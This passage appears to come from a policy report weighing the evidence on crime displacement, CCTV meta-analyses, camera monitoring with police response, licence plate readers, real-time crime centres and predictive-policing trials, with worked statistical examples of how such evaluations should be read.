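The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports results from a 2009 review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a place to make crime harder or riskier there. It also describes a review of hot-spot policing, in which officers concentrate on small, high-crime areas. Of the five hot-spot studies that looked for displacement, none found substantial displacement nearby, and four found possible diffusion of benefits. Bowers and colleagues later pooled 16 studies of police initiatives in small areas.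 Crime fell significantly in the target areas, while the change in the surrounding buffer areas leaned towards diffusion but was not significant.

Displacement is likely to be incomplete because offenders know some streets and methods better than others, and finding new ones takes time and effort. When police and street closures disrupted a street prostitution market in London, many of the women left the trade instead of moving. Tighter security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s reduced robberies there with no sign of a shift to bank robbery.

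### Whether displacement is really rare

The usual summary of this research is that displacement is uncommon and diffusion is at least as likely. The counts from Guerette and Bowers's review support this only for displacement from one place to another. They cover 572 separate checks, because many studies included more than one.

| Form | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
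| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

For the other four forms, displacement was more common than diffusion (28% versus 17% overall). Researchers rarely looked for displacement in time, but when they did, they found it more often than any other form. The table has no row for new offenders replacing those arrested. Displacement to other offences may also not appear in police records, for example if a robber switches to internet fraud or shoplifting, which victims seldom report.

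The counts also do not distinguish between failing to detect displacement and showing that none occurred. Thirteen of the 102 evaluations had enough data to estimate the size of any displacement, and in these it was usually smaller than the gain. This is evidence against complete displacement, but weaker evidence against partial displacement, which a small study can easily miss.

Evidence of diffusion needs the same scrutiny. *Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area-based interventions* examined the New Deal for Communities, a regeneration programme that gave 39 poor English neighbourhoods about £50 million each. The researchers drew five rings, each 200 metres wide, around every neighbourhood where crime had fallen more than expected. They found displacement in 2% of the 383 rings they tested and diffusion in 23%.

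These figures are not decisive, because the test for an unusual fall was lenient. A neighbourhood passed if its result was in the best 15% of the range for similar areas, so up to about 15% of cases would pass by chance alone. Of the 576 cases, 77 (13%) passed. Many of those falls may have been ordinary fluctuations in local crime, which the surrounding streets would tend to share even without diffusion. The apparent diffusion also never lasted into the next year for the same type of crime around the same neighbourhood.

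*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest attempt to measure these effects, an experiment in Bogotá in 2016. The researchers worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 street segments with security problems to extra policing, better municipal services, both or neither. For eight months, police nearly doubled their patrol time on 756 segments, from 92 minutes a day to 169. The city improved lighting and cleaning on 201, including 75 that also got the extra patrols. The researchers also followed another 77,848 segments within 250 metres of those in the experiment. To measure spillovers, they compared untreated streets at different distances from treated ones, using those too far away to be affected as controls.

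By the study's estimates, the measures prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets, but the city as a whole had about 800 more crimes than it would otherwise have had, a rise of 2%. The 90% interval for the citywide change included zero. Taken literally, these figures mean about 900 extra crimes elsewhere, nine times the number prevented on the treated streets. Simple displacement can't explain that, because it would move at most the 100 prevented crimes. Probably the spillover estimate is too high, the direct effect estimate is too low, or both.

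The results appear to rule out a citywide reduction of more than 2% to 3%, but they are consistent with anything from complete displacement to several hundred crimes prevented by diffusion. Bogotá therefore does not show that extra patrols backfire, though it does show how hard it is to detect crime that spreads thinly. Nine hundred extra crimes over 77,848 segments is one for every 86 segments in eight months. The typical hot-spot study has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. If each of 30 hot spots had a buffer of 40 segments, spillovers at the Bogotá rate would add about 14 crimes to the roughly 350 expected in an average part of the city that size, and chance alone could change that count by about 50.

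Displacement seems to depend on the type of crime. Across Bogotá, property crimes rose by an estimated 990 while violent crimes fell by an estimated 177. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief with a lasting motive goes elsewhere, whereas a fight that police prevent may not happen somewhere else instead. If so, the offences that cities most often hope to reduce with plate readers, such as car theft, are among the most likely to move.

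The evidence suggests that preventing crime in one place does not move all of it next door. Some crime may still move, particularly when offenders plan their crimes or the system covers only some of the places they know.

### Systems that recognise people and vehicles

An ordinary camera raises the risk of being caught for anyone who considers offending in the place it covers. Live facial recognition raises that risk mainly for people on the watchlist, and a plate reader mainly for drivers of listed vehicles. This difference affects who might move their offending elsewhere, how far they might go and where the benefits of an arrest appear.

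If five wanted burglars start avoiding a town centre while everyone else behaves as before, total crime there may change too little to notice. The five also have no reason to stop just beyond the cameras. They might go to the next town that doesn't use facial recognition, leaving the buffer unaffected. With plate readers, offenders would move along the roads. Blattman and colleagues mention an experiment in India in which drunk drivers responded to police checkpoints by taking other routes. A sensible buffer for plate readers would therefore cover the roads and towns to which a driver could easily divert, rather than a circle around each camera. As a network grows, the nearest unmonitored road gets further away, which may discourage some offenders but also moves any remaining displacement further from where evaluators usually look.

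Temporal displacement is more plausible for facial recognition than for permanent CCTV, because many deployments last only a few hours. A thief who sees the camera van can come back the next day. An evaluator should compare whole weeks that include an operation with similar weeks that don't. Comparing only the hours of operation would count a postponed theft as prevented.

Arrests can also reduce crime beyond the monitored area. In the Croydon pilot, about 39% of the offences that led to arrests took place outside Croydon. If the people arrested would otherwise have kept offending in the same pattern, counting only Croydon's crime would miss nearly two-fifths of the crimes prevented by jailing them.

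Some offenders will also change their methods to avoid recognition. Alerts and arrests would then fall while crime continued, and a police force might mistake the drop for deterrence.

Because these effects follow people, evaluators could compare the offences linked to people on a watchlist, wherever they occurred, before and after the system started. But police can link an offence to a person only after identifying a suspect, so a system that helps them identify suspects would make the same people appear to commit more crime. Measuring total crime across a region avoids that bias and includes any displacement or diffusion within the region, but a modest effect from a few cameras would be too small to see in such a large count. To detect it, a study would need many monitored sites, far enough apart that the effects of one do not reach the next.

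## Why cameras work in some settings and not in others

Detecting a modest effect takes many sites, which a meta-analysis can provide by pooling the results of existing studies into one estimate. In the two main meta-analyses of CCTV, cameras reduced crime by an average of 16% and 13%, but the results of individual schemes ranged from large falls in crime to substantial rises. A city needs to understand that variation as well as the average to judge what AI cameras would do on a particular street.

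### How a meta-analysis pools results

Welsh and Farrington (2008), in *Effects of Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Crime*, looked for evaluations that counted crime before and after in an area with cameras and in a reasonably similar area without them. They accepted 44 and rejected 48, mostly because those had no comparison area. (They published the results again in 2009, and the review often carries that date.) For 41 of the 44 they could calculate an effect:

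ratio = (cameras before × comparison after) ÷ (cameras after × comparison before)

In Gillingham, a town in Kent, crime in the town centre, which had cameras, fell from 1,376 to 886 offences a year, while crime in a comparison town centre fell from 1,298 to 1,233. The ratio of these two changes is (1,376 × 1,233) ÷ (886 × 1,298) = 1.48. Since 1 ÷ 1.48 = 0.68, crime in Gillingham's centre was 32% lower than if it had followed the comparison centre's trend.

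The pooled result is a weighted average of the logarithms of these ratios. If cameras had the same true effect everywhere, each study's weight would be 1 divided by the variance of its estimate, and Newcastle's large study would count about 12 times as much as Birmingham's small one. But a precise result from Newcastle is precise only about Newcastle. When effects differ between places, researchers use a random-effects model, which adds the variance of the true effects (τ²) to each study's own variance:

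weight = 1 ÷ (variance of the study's estimate + τ²)

With the τ² that the 41 studies imply, Newcastle counts only about 1.5 times as much as Birmingham.

| Schemes | Number | Average change in crime | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 6 | −51% | −66% to −28% |
| Public transport | 4 | −23% | −48% to +15% |
| City and town centres | 20 | −7% | −17% to +3% |
| Public housing | 8 | −7% | −28% to +20% |
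| All British schemes | 34 | −19% | −28% to −9% |
| All other countries | 7 | +3% | −8% to +16% |
| All schemes | 41 | −16% | −24% to −7% |

Crime fell significantly in 15 schemes and rose significantly in three, and the changes in the other 23 could have been due to chance. Chance explains only about 10% of the variation in results between studies. Car parks account for much of the average fall in crime and for most of the apparent advantage of British schemes over those elsewhere.

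### Why the average does not predict the next site

The interval from −24% to −7% describes the uncertainty about the average scheme's result. A city about to install cameras needs to know how far its own result might be from that average. A prediction interval gives that range.

Suppose that nine towns have installed cameras, and that each has so much crime that chance hardly affects its result. Relative to comparison areas, crime changed by −35%, −30%, −25%, −20%, −15%, −10%, −5%, 0% and +5%. The average is a fall of 15%. The standard deviation of the effects, τ, is about 13.7 percentage points, and the standard error of the average (SE) is 13.7 ÷ √9 = 4.6. The two intervals are

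confidence interval = average ± t × SE

prediction interval = average ± t × √(SE² + τ²)

Here t is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies, and for nine towns it is 2.3. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 26% to a fall of 4%, so cameras reduce crime on average. The prediction interval for a new town runs from a fall of 48% to a rise of 18%. More studies would not make this prediction much more precise. With 900 towns that varied in the same way, the confidence interval would shrink to a fall of between 14% and 16%, but the prediction interval would still run from a fall of 42% to a rise of 12%.

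The same formula, applied to Welsh and Farrington's published figures, gives a prediction interval from a fall of 54% to a rise of 52%. For city and town centres alone, the interval runs from a fall of 41% to a rise of 46%. It is widest for car parks, from a fall of 86% to a rise of 68%, partly because six schemes are too few to show how much results vary between car parks.

Some of this spread comes from the evaluations rather than the cameras. Poorly matched comparison areas, regression to the mean and changes in reporting can raise or lower individual results. The true effect of cameras therefore probably varies less than these intervals suggest. The intervals are still a fair guide to how much the next evaluation of the same kind may differ from the average.

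### Which schemes did better

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) updated the review and pooled 76 evaluations. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) reproduces the updated results by type of scheme and offence. The percentages below use the same conversion as before. In active monitoring, people watch the feeds live and can call for a response, while passive systems only record.

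| Schemes or offences | Number | Average change in crime | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All schemes | 76 | −13% | −18% to −7% |
| Car parks | 8 | −37% | −58% to −5% |
| British schemes | 34 | −21% | −29% to −11% |
| Active monitoring | 54 | −15% | −21% to −7% |
| Passive monitoring | not given | −2% | −7% to +5% |
| Cameras alone | 36 | −8% | −15% to +1% |
| Cameras and one other measure | 26 | −7% | −15% to +2% |
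| Cameras and several other measures | 14 | −34% | −47% to −18% |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | −14% | −25% to −2% |
| Violent crime | 29 | −5% | −14% to +5% |

City centres again showed no significant fall in crime on average. Piza and colleagues found a significant fall, of 17%, only when they used the largest effect from each study instead of the average across offences, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018). That makes 17% an upper bound on the expected reduction.

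The groups in the table overlap so much that it is hard to tell whether live monitoring or added measures, such as patrols and better lighting, make cameras more effective. Twelve of the 14 schemes with several other measures were British, as were six of the eight car parks. None of the passive schemes were British, while at least 30 of the 54 active ones were, so comparing active with passive monitoring also compares Britain with other countries.

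If the 30 British active schemes reduced crime by 21%, as British schemes did overall, and every scheme counted equally, then the other 24 active schemes would have reduced crime by only roughly 6%, compared with 2% for passive schemes.

The 34% figure also measures the combined effect of cameras and other security measures. The comparison areas usually had no new fences, lights or guards either, so a car park that added all of these without cameras might have done nearly as well. Schemes that combined cameras with only one other measure did no better than cameras alone.

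*Private Security and Closed-Circuit Television (CCTV) Surveillance* (Welsh, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) found larger effects where private guards ran the cameras than where police did. Guards may have a real advantage because they are often on site. The setting may also explain the difference again, since guards usually run the cameras in car parks.

Later studies loosely fit the same pattern. Crime fell significantly in six of the 12 that Piza counts. If cameras never worked, chance would produce such a result in fewer than one of the 12. Four of the six successes combined cameras with measures such as directed patrols, or better lighting and signs. Crime did not fall significantly in the two studies where the only addition was another police technology, plate readers in one and gunshot sensors in the other. Two studies are too few to establish that such combinations fail, but they don't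 support the idea that adding more sensors can substitute for adding people.

### Car parks under stricter tests

The success of cameras in car parks looks less certain in studies with stronger designs. *Surveillance cameras and crime* (Alexandrie, 2017) reviewed seven randomised and natural experiments. In a natural experiment, something unrelated to crime, such as the time officials take to process a permit, determines which places get cameras first. This makes it less likely that cameras went where crime was about to fall anyway.

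| Place | Sites studied | Change in total crime |
|---|---|---|
| Streets in Montevideo, Uruguay | 277 | −28% |
| Streets in Medellín, Colombia | 587 | −24% |
| Stockholm subway, city centre stations | part of 100 | −25% |
| Stockholm subway, suburban stations | part of 100 | No fall |
| Commuter car parks, Washington DC | 100 | No significant change |

These results nearly reverse the earlier ones, since crime clearly fell in streets but not in car parks. In the Washington trial, researchers randomly chose which car parks got a mixture of real and dummy cameras. Alexandrie suggests that the lack of live monitoring may explain the failure. Or the earlier British studies may have exaggerated the benefit, because of regression to the mean or the lighting and fencing that came with the cameras. All six car park schemes in Welsh and Farrington's review included such extras.

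*The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol* (Piza, Caplan and colleagues, 2014) describes an evaluation of a car park. The researchers found a significant drop in vehicle crime when they compared the year before with the year after, but no effect when they looked for a break in the monthly figures.

The trial suggests that knowing cameras are in a car park isn't enough to predict whether they will work. It doesn't show that they never work in car parks, because it tested a different system from Hawkeye, the British scheme in which guards watched nearly every parking space and which added lighting and fences at the same time.

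### The argument from active monitoring to AI

Advocates of AI cameras usually start from the difference between active and passive systems. They argue that live monitoring reduces crime, but that people can watch only a few screens while software can monitor every feed at once. They conclude that AI cameras will reduce crime wherever a city installs them.

The first premise has some support beyond the averages. Welsh and Farrington list both the number of cameras per operator and the share of the area in view for eight British schemes outside town centres, all from the study by Gill and Spriggs:

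| Scheme | Cameras per operator | Area in view | Crime relative to comparison area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkeye car parks | 123–153 | 95–100% | −70% |
| Westcap Estate | 20–60 | 62% | −46% |
| Northern Estate | 25–40 | 87% | −25% |
| City outskirts | 48 | 68% | −25% |
| Eastcap Estate | 50 | 29% | −3% |
| Deploy Estate | 49–66 | 34% | +18% |
| Dual Estate | 67 | 9% | +28% |
| Southcap Estate | 148 | 73% | +32% |

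In the seven residential areas, results tended to be better where each operator had fewer cameras, as we would expect if attention mattered. But most of the areas with fewer cameras per operator also had better coverage, and several of the differences could be due to chance. The largest fall in crime was at Hawkeye, where each operator had more than 120 cameras, so close watching can hardly have been the main cause. The San Francisco results also cast some doubt on the importance of attention. Alexandrie reports that property crime fell by about 30% near cameras there that nobody watched live, though that result was significant only at the 10% level.

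The second premise, that software can watch every feed, is mostly true of detection. Piza and colleagues cite an estimate that 20 cameras produce more than 43 million images a day, far more than a person can look at. Software also doesn't get tired. But a system that only raises alerts still needs a good operator to judge whether a scuffle is serious, follow a suspect from one camera to the next and persuade a dispatcher to send a car.

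Newark, New Jersey, shows why the conclusion may not follow even if both premises hold. In the first 19 weeks of its CCTV system, operators reported about 27 incidents a week. After the city expanded to 146 cameras, with two operators on each shift, they reported about two a week. Overload is probably part of the explanation, but operators given more cameras can still watch the old ones, so overload alone hardly explains a drop of more than 90% in the total.

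The operators also said they routinely ignored incidents because their reports joined the same queue as ordinary calls to the police and officers would arrive too late. "By the time the radio car gets there they'll be long gone," one told researchers. Gaffney and colleagues describe the same problem in British control rooms, where operators watched crimes happen and could only dial 999, and their calls got no priority.

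Suppose a police district can answer ten camera alerts a shift, and its operators currently send five. Software that sends 100 alerts can at most double the number of incidents officers reach. It could still help by picking out the ten most serious, but that depends on how well it ranks incidents, not on how many feeds it covers. The argument for AI cameras is strongest where responders have time to spare but incidents go undetected, as with a guard who sits in a car park office with no alerts to answer.

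None of the large CCTV reviews tested this. In a summary of the 2019 review, the Victorian Government noted that new technologies might improve monitoring but that their effectiveness was still untested.

### Watching or responding: the Newark trial

In 2011, Piza, Caplan and colleagues worked with the Newark police on a trial that removed both obstacles. They grouped 38 camera schemes into 19 pairs with similar levels of crime and randomly chose one of each pair for treatment. An extra operator watched only the treated schemes and could radio two patrol cars directly, bypassing the queue. The officers had no other calls to answer. They drove unmarked cars so that more visible policing would not account for any effect. The trial was meant to run from 8 pm to midnight, Wednesday to Saturday, for 11 weeks.

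The operators reported 74 incidents, compared with four from these schemes in the same weeks of the previous year. Officers took action on 64 of the 74, including 39 arrests. The researchers then used calls to the police to compare crime in the treated and untreated schemes, adjusting for the previous year's figures.

| Period | Violent crime | Social disorder | Drug activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of the operation | −48%* | −49%* | −6% |
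| Whole days with an operation | −40%* | −33% | −27% |
| All 11 weeks | −22% | −41%* | −12% |

*Significant at the 10% level that the researchers chose because the trial was small.

These effects are large but uncertain. The 95% interval for violent crime during the operation runs from a fall of about 1% to a fall of 73%. The treated schemes also happened to start with more violence in those hours, with 40 incidents against 21 in the untreated schemes. During the trial they had 25 against 34. Regression to the mean would produce some of that reversal. Random assignment makes it fair to compare the trial period alone, and there the treated schemes had 26% fewer incidents, a gap that chance could easily cause. For disorder over the full 11 weeks, the treated schemes had more incidents, 210 against 195, so the estimated fall of 41% depends on how well the model adjusted for the treated schemes'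 higher starting level.

If the trial did reduce violence, it can't show whether the watching or the response was responsible, because no group of schemes got only the extra operator or only the cars. Alexandrie left the trial out of a review of cameras for a related reason, because both groups already had cameras and the treatment was, in effect, police patrols.

Other evidence from Newark suggests the response was necessary. The same cameras without dedicated cars had little effect on most types of crime, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes. In the 11 weeks after the trial ended, violent crime in the treated schemes was only 2% lower than in the others, though the extra watching had stopped along with the extra response.

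If Newark expanded the trial to all 75 of its camera schemes, software might do the extra operator's job, but the city would need about eight dedicated cars instead of two to provide the same response. It would probably need more than eight, because the other schemes were further apart. Newark had recently dismissed 167 police officers, and the cuts had already forced the researchers to make the trial smaller than planned.

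### Real-time crime centres

Chicago tried a more permanent way to connect cameras with officers. Its police districts have Strategic Decision Support Centers, an example of what American police call real-time crime centres. Staff there use camera feeds, gunshot alerts, plate-reader records and crime forecasts.

Piza summarises three studies of the Chicago centres. One found that ten categories of serious crime fell by roughly 3% to 17% after the centres opened. Another found that clearance of violent crime rose by about 5%. The third, which found no effect on clearance from gunshot sensors and cameras alone, also found that police were 19% to 24% more likely to clear non-fatal shootings in districts with an active centre.

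This contrast suggests that trained staff who use the information matter more than the number of sensors. But a new centre brings software, staff and new police routines together, so their effects are hard to separate. Districts that got a centre early may also have differed from the rest in ways that affected crime. Studies outside Chicago have also found higher clearance rates for violent crime, but Piza warns that the evidence comes from a few cities and that staffing varies greatly between centres.

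Piza also notes that 25 of 40 large American cities with regular crime data have such centres, and that homicides fell in 17 of these 25 between 2019 and 2025. This is not evidence for or against the centres without the number of declines among the other 15 cities. If homicides fell in ten of those, the share would be about the same in both groups.

### What must match before a result carries over

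Whether cameras deter offenders or bring help in time depends on the type of offence, the layout, the staffing, the response time and public awareness. A result from one place should carry over to another only if the two are alike in these respects.

The type of offence matters most for deterrence. Measured effects are larger for vehicle crime than for violence, which would fit with cameras mainly deterring planned offences, but the way police record crime may explain part of the difference. In one study of several British town centres, described by Welsh and Farrington, hospitals treated fewer assault victims after cameras were installed, even though police recorded more assaults. A city should not use a fall in car theft to predict fewer stabbings, and should be equally careful about concluding from police records that cameras do not reduce violence.

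Layout determines how much the cameras can see and how easily offenders can avoid them. A car park has a boundary and few exits, whereas drug dealers on a street can move round the corner, and some have told researchers that they work in blind spots. Software can't detect anything hidden from the camera, and what the camera can see may change with the seasons. Gaffney and colleagues report that some British schemes chose camera positions in winter and lost the view when the trees came into leaf.

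The Stockholm subway is the most useful comparison for staffing and response time because its suburban and central stations belonged to one system. Cameras reduced crime only in the central stations, where guards and police were close by. Their proximity may not be the whole reason, since central stations also attract more pickpockets, but a city with response times of 20 minutes has little reason to expect the same result. The relevant response time is the time from the event to the arrival of somebody who can act, at the hours when the offence usually happens, because the wait on a Saturday night can be much longer than the average for all police calls.

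Public awareness can change after the cameras go up. In interviews with prisoners that Piza, Caplan and colleagues cite, most did not see CCTV as a serious threat and worried more about whether police would respond. Prisoners who had been caught with the help of cameras were more likely to take them seriously. In Hartlepool, in the north of England, car theft fell much more in car parks with cameras than in others, but Tilley found that this advantage faded over time. Thieves may have learned that the risk was lower than it looked. A six-month pilot with heavy press coverage could measure the early deterrent effect and miss its decline.

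These conditions also apply when a place changes its technology. Suppose a town replaces two experienced operators with software that detects fights and sends alerts to the ordinary police queue. The offences, streets and signs stay the same, but the town has lost the people who knew which fights were serious and whom to call. The 15% average for active monitoring came from schemes that had such people, so it is not an estimate of the new system's effect.

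## Separating what the AI adds from what the patrol does

When a police force introduces new software, it often sends extra officers to act on it. If crime then falls, the software, the officers or both may be responsible. Whether an evaluation can separate their effects depends on what it tests the system against (the comparator).

Suppose a district would have 100 car thefts a year with no police, 80 with ordinary patrol, 72 with an extra marked car as well, and 66 if that car had plate readers. With the readers, the district has 34 fewer thefts than with no police, 14 fewer than with ordinary patrol, and 6 fewer than with the extra car but no readers. Each figure is a correct answer to "does it work?", but the readers themselves prevent only 6 thefts.

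The right comparison depends on the decision. A city that has neither the car nor the readers, and can only buy them together, needs to know their combined effect, which is 14 thefts prevented, while a city that already runs the extra car needs to know how many more the readers prevent, which is 6. Although the readers work, they are the worse purchase if the same money would buy enough extra patrol hours to prevent 8 thefts.

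### Four groups instead of two

A factorial design tests two measures at once by trying every combination of them. Suppose a police force randomly divides 40 similar districts into four groups of ten, with these average results:

| Car thefts per district | Without readers | With readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patrol | 80 | 77 |
| Ordinary patrol and an extra car | 72 | 66 |

The effect of adding readers is the difference between the two figures in a row:

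effect on ordinary patrol = 77 − 80 = −3

effect with the extra car = 66 − 72 = −6

interaction = (−6) − (−3) = −3

The interaction is the difference between these two effects. Here, readers prevent three more thefts where there is an extra patrol car, perhaps because someone is free to chase the cars they identify. An evaluator who had only the 80 and the 66 would see 14 fewer thefts but could not tell that the extra patrol car alone would have prevented 8 of them.

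The average effect of the readers, 4.5 fewer thefts, is estimated from all 40 districts. The margin of error for the interaction is twice as large, so estimating it as precisely would take four times as many districts.

Most trials have fewer than four groups. In Newark's camera trial, for example, one group had an extra operator and dedicated patrol cars, and another had neither.

### Plate readers on patrol cars

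Lum, Hibdon and colleagues (2011), in *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots*, tested license plate readers in Alexandria and Fairfax County, Virginia. They randomly chose 15 of 30 car-theft hot spots for visits by officers with readers, while the other 15 had policing as usual. The officers drove through a hot spot scanning plates, then parked and scanned passing traffic, for up to 30 minutes in all. According to *Micro Places*, a summary in the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix (an online catalogue of police research), there was no discernible difference between the two groups in car theft, other car crime or crime in general.

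Because only the hot spots with readers got extra visits, a fall in crime could have come from the readers or the visits. Crime did not fall, but the test was too small to rule out an effect from either. Four officers worked up to 30 days each and visited five hot spots a day, which makes at most 40 visits per hot spot. At half an hour a visit, that is 20 hours over 14 weeks, or about 12 minutes a day. Carr, in *Estimating the Crime-Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers*, counts only 33 alerts in the whole trial, ten of them for stolen cars or plates, and doubts that this was enough to change what thieves believed about their risk. Lum and colleagues limit their conclusion to small numbers of patrols used in this way.

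A trial in Mesa, Arizona, had three of the four groups in a factorial design, leaving out normal patrol with plate readers. Taylor, Koper and Woods (2011), in *Combating Auto Theft in Arizona*, identified 117 stretches of road that car thieves were likely to use and assigned them at random. On 45 routes, a special unit of four officers in four cars used plate readers. On another 45, the same unit typed plates into its car computers. The remaining 27 had only normal patrol. The unit spent about an hour a day on each of its routes for eight days over two weeks.

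| First phase, 30 weeks | Unit with readers | Unit checking by hand | Normal patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plates checked | 457,369 | 59,073 | – |
| Matches to stolen cars | 16 | 6 | – |
| Matches to stolen plates | 8 | 0 | – |
| Arrests for stolen cars or plates | 4 | 0 | – |
| Stolen cars recovered | 10 | 5 | – |
| Thefts per route, two weeks before | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Thefts per route, two weeks of patrol | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
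| Thefts per route, two weeks after | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The plate readers helped the unit find stolen cars, but less than you would expect from the number of plates they scanned. Officers checking plates by hand found one stolen car for about every 9,800 plates, compared with one for every 28,600 with the readers. The officers working by hand were probably choosing cars that were more likely to be stolen.

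Recorded theft fell on the routes with readers, but it fell more on the routes with normal patrol. Taylor and colleagues also analysed all 17 two-week periods together and estimated that theft on the routes with readers after the patrols was the same as it would have been under normal patrol. But the 95% interval implied by their figures ranges from a 48% fall to a 91% rise.

Surprisingly, in the same analysis, recorded theft on routes where officers checked plates by hand was 75% lower than under normal patrol in the two weeks afterwards, and calls to the police about car theft also fell by 75%. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the unit was more visible when it worked by hand, because officers drove slowly round streets and car parks, pausing often. With readers, they tended to make a quick pass and then park. If so, the readers made officers less of a deterrent by changing how they patrolled,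 and a department could avoid this by telling officers with readers to keep moving.

The fall may also have been due to chance. It is based on roughly two recorded thefts where about eight would have been expected, and the interval runs from a fall of 94% to no change. Theft did not fall during the patrols. In a second phase, the unit worked in larger zones of about 1.2 square miles, 18 in each group, and neither method significantly affected theft. Carr describes a further analysis of the experiment that found fewer drug-related calls for several weeks on the routes with readers. Testing several kinds of offence can easily produce a result like that by chance, so the finding would need to be replicated.

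The design could not show every way readers might reduce theft. Four arrests were too few to change the number of thefts in a city with more than 1,300 a year. Any benefit from jailing those thieves would also have reached the routes with normal patrol, so the comparison would not have shown it. The trial mainly tested short-term local deterrence, even though three of the unit's four cars were unmarked.

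Taylor and colleagues also report that the unit recovered about 0.15 cars a shift with readers during the experiment, but 0.63 to 0.75 in later weeks, when it could choose where to go. This suggests that the random schedule reduced recoveries. It does not show how much the readers contributed to the higher figure, because nobody checked plates by hand while also free to choose where to go.

Koper and colleagues later tested more directly what readers add, in a large suburban jurisdiction in 2017. According to the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix, they identified 42 small high-crime areas and randomly assigned half to patrols with readers and half to hot-spot patrols without them. This separated the effect of the technology from that of extra policing. Each visit was meant to last 15 to 30 minutes.

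The analysis covered 785 patrols at 33 hot spots. Officers with license plate readers recovered more stolen cars but did not make more arrests. The readers did not reduce the chance of a new call about crime or disorder while the officer was there. They also did not affect how soon the next call came after the officer left, or how serious it was.

This is the best evidence that mounting readers on ordinary patrol cars adds little immediate deterrence, but it has weaknesses. The 785 patrols averaged about 24 per hot spot over four and a half months, or one every six days, although the plan was for one to three a day. Nine areas are missing from the analysis, which would weaken the randomisation if they differed from the others. Counting calls of every kind could also hide an effect on car theft alone.

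### What the "Ineffective" rating covers

The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site rates license plate recognition "Ineffective", which it defines as unlikely to produce the intended outcomes. The rating is based on the Virginia trial and the first phase of the Arizona trial. The site compares license plate recognition with policing as usual in Virginia, but with the unit that checked plates by hand in Arizona.

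The rating is a fair warning to a department that expects a few readers on patrol cars to reduce crime, but it is too strong as a verdict on the technology. Neither trial found a significant fall in crime, though the Arizona interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm. The rating is also based only on findings about crime, so it does not take into account the additional cars that the readers helped recover. City Journal points out that both trials provide little evidence about today's networks of fixed cameras. Separate evidence on those networks comes from towns that adopted them at different times.

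*Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2025) reviews many tests of plate readers and concludes that a police technology's effect depends heavily on how a department implements it. Arizona is an example of this if Taylor and colleagues are right about the parked cars.

### Patrol-planning software in Los Angeles

Patrol-planning software can reduce crime only if officers go where it suggests, and patrolling hot spots can reduce crime even when no software chose them. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier experiment in Philadelphia in which officers on foot patrolled 60 hot spots for 16 hours a day, five days a week. Crime there was 23% lower than in 60 similar places. The researchers had found the hot spots by ranking places on their crimes over the previous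 three years, with more weight on recent years, a calculation that a spreadsheet can do. To show what the software adds, an evaluation has to compare it with a cheaper way of directing patrols, such as this ranking.

Mohler and colleagues put that question to the test in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Their model is the one in PredPol, a commercial product whose developers were among the trial's authors (*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) makes the identification). The model divides the city into boxes 150 metres across and estimates the rate of crime in each:

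rate now = μ + sum over past crimes of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the box's usual daily rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the extra risk fades. Suppose a box normally has 12 crimes a year, so μ is 0.033 a day, and both θ and ω are 0.1. A burglary today then raises the daily rate by 0.01, or about 30%, and half of this extra risk is gone in a week.

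Each day the software and a human crime analyst separately picked 20 boxes per shift. A random draw then decided whose map officers got for the next 24 hours. The maps looked the same, and neither officers nor their supervisors knew that there were two kinds. Commanders told officers to use any spare time to "get in the box" and police it as they saw fit. The experiment ran for 510 days in total across the divisions. Officers did the same kind of patrol on all of those days, so the experiment compared the software with the analysts rather than patrol with no patrol.

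The software predicted crime better than the analysts did. On days when officers in the Southwest division had the analyst's map, the software's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes. On days when they had the software's map, the analyst's boxes contained 2.1%. Two English police divisions sent no officers to either set of boxes. The software's boxes contained 9.8% of crimes in one division and 6.8% in the other, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's. The software also saved time, since the Los Angeles analysts each spent up to two hours a day on their maps.

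Much of this advantage may come from using a longer history. The analysts in Los Angeles concentrated on the past week's crimes, while the software used a full year's. Its predictions changed slowly: 97% of its boxes in Southwest were the same the next day, and 62% were the same after a month. Mohler and colleagues also found that the software did better than maps of the last three and seven days' crimes. A fairer simple comparison would be a list of the boxes with the most crimes in the past year, which would also favour places with lasting problems.

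#### Whether the better predictions reduced crime

The trial's best-known result is that patrols using the software reduced crime by an average of 7.4% "as a function of patrol time". *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts*, an Inter-American Development Bank summary, gives this as 4.3 fewer crimes a week at average patrol levels. The effect of patrols using the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

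The 7.4% comes from relating the amount of crime to the time officers spent in the boxes, not from comparing software days with analyst days. The random draw decided which map officers used but not how long they spent in the boxes. On a busy day there is more crime and officers have less spare time, so crime and patrol time could be linked even if the patrols prevented nothing.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain by crime prevented inside the software's boxes alone. Preventing every crime in Southwest's boxes would have cut the division's total by 4.7%. A 7.4% fall would require the patrols to prevent crime elsewhere too, through arrests or a diffusion of benefits. That is possible, but it is a stronger claim than saying officers disrupted crime where they patrolled.

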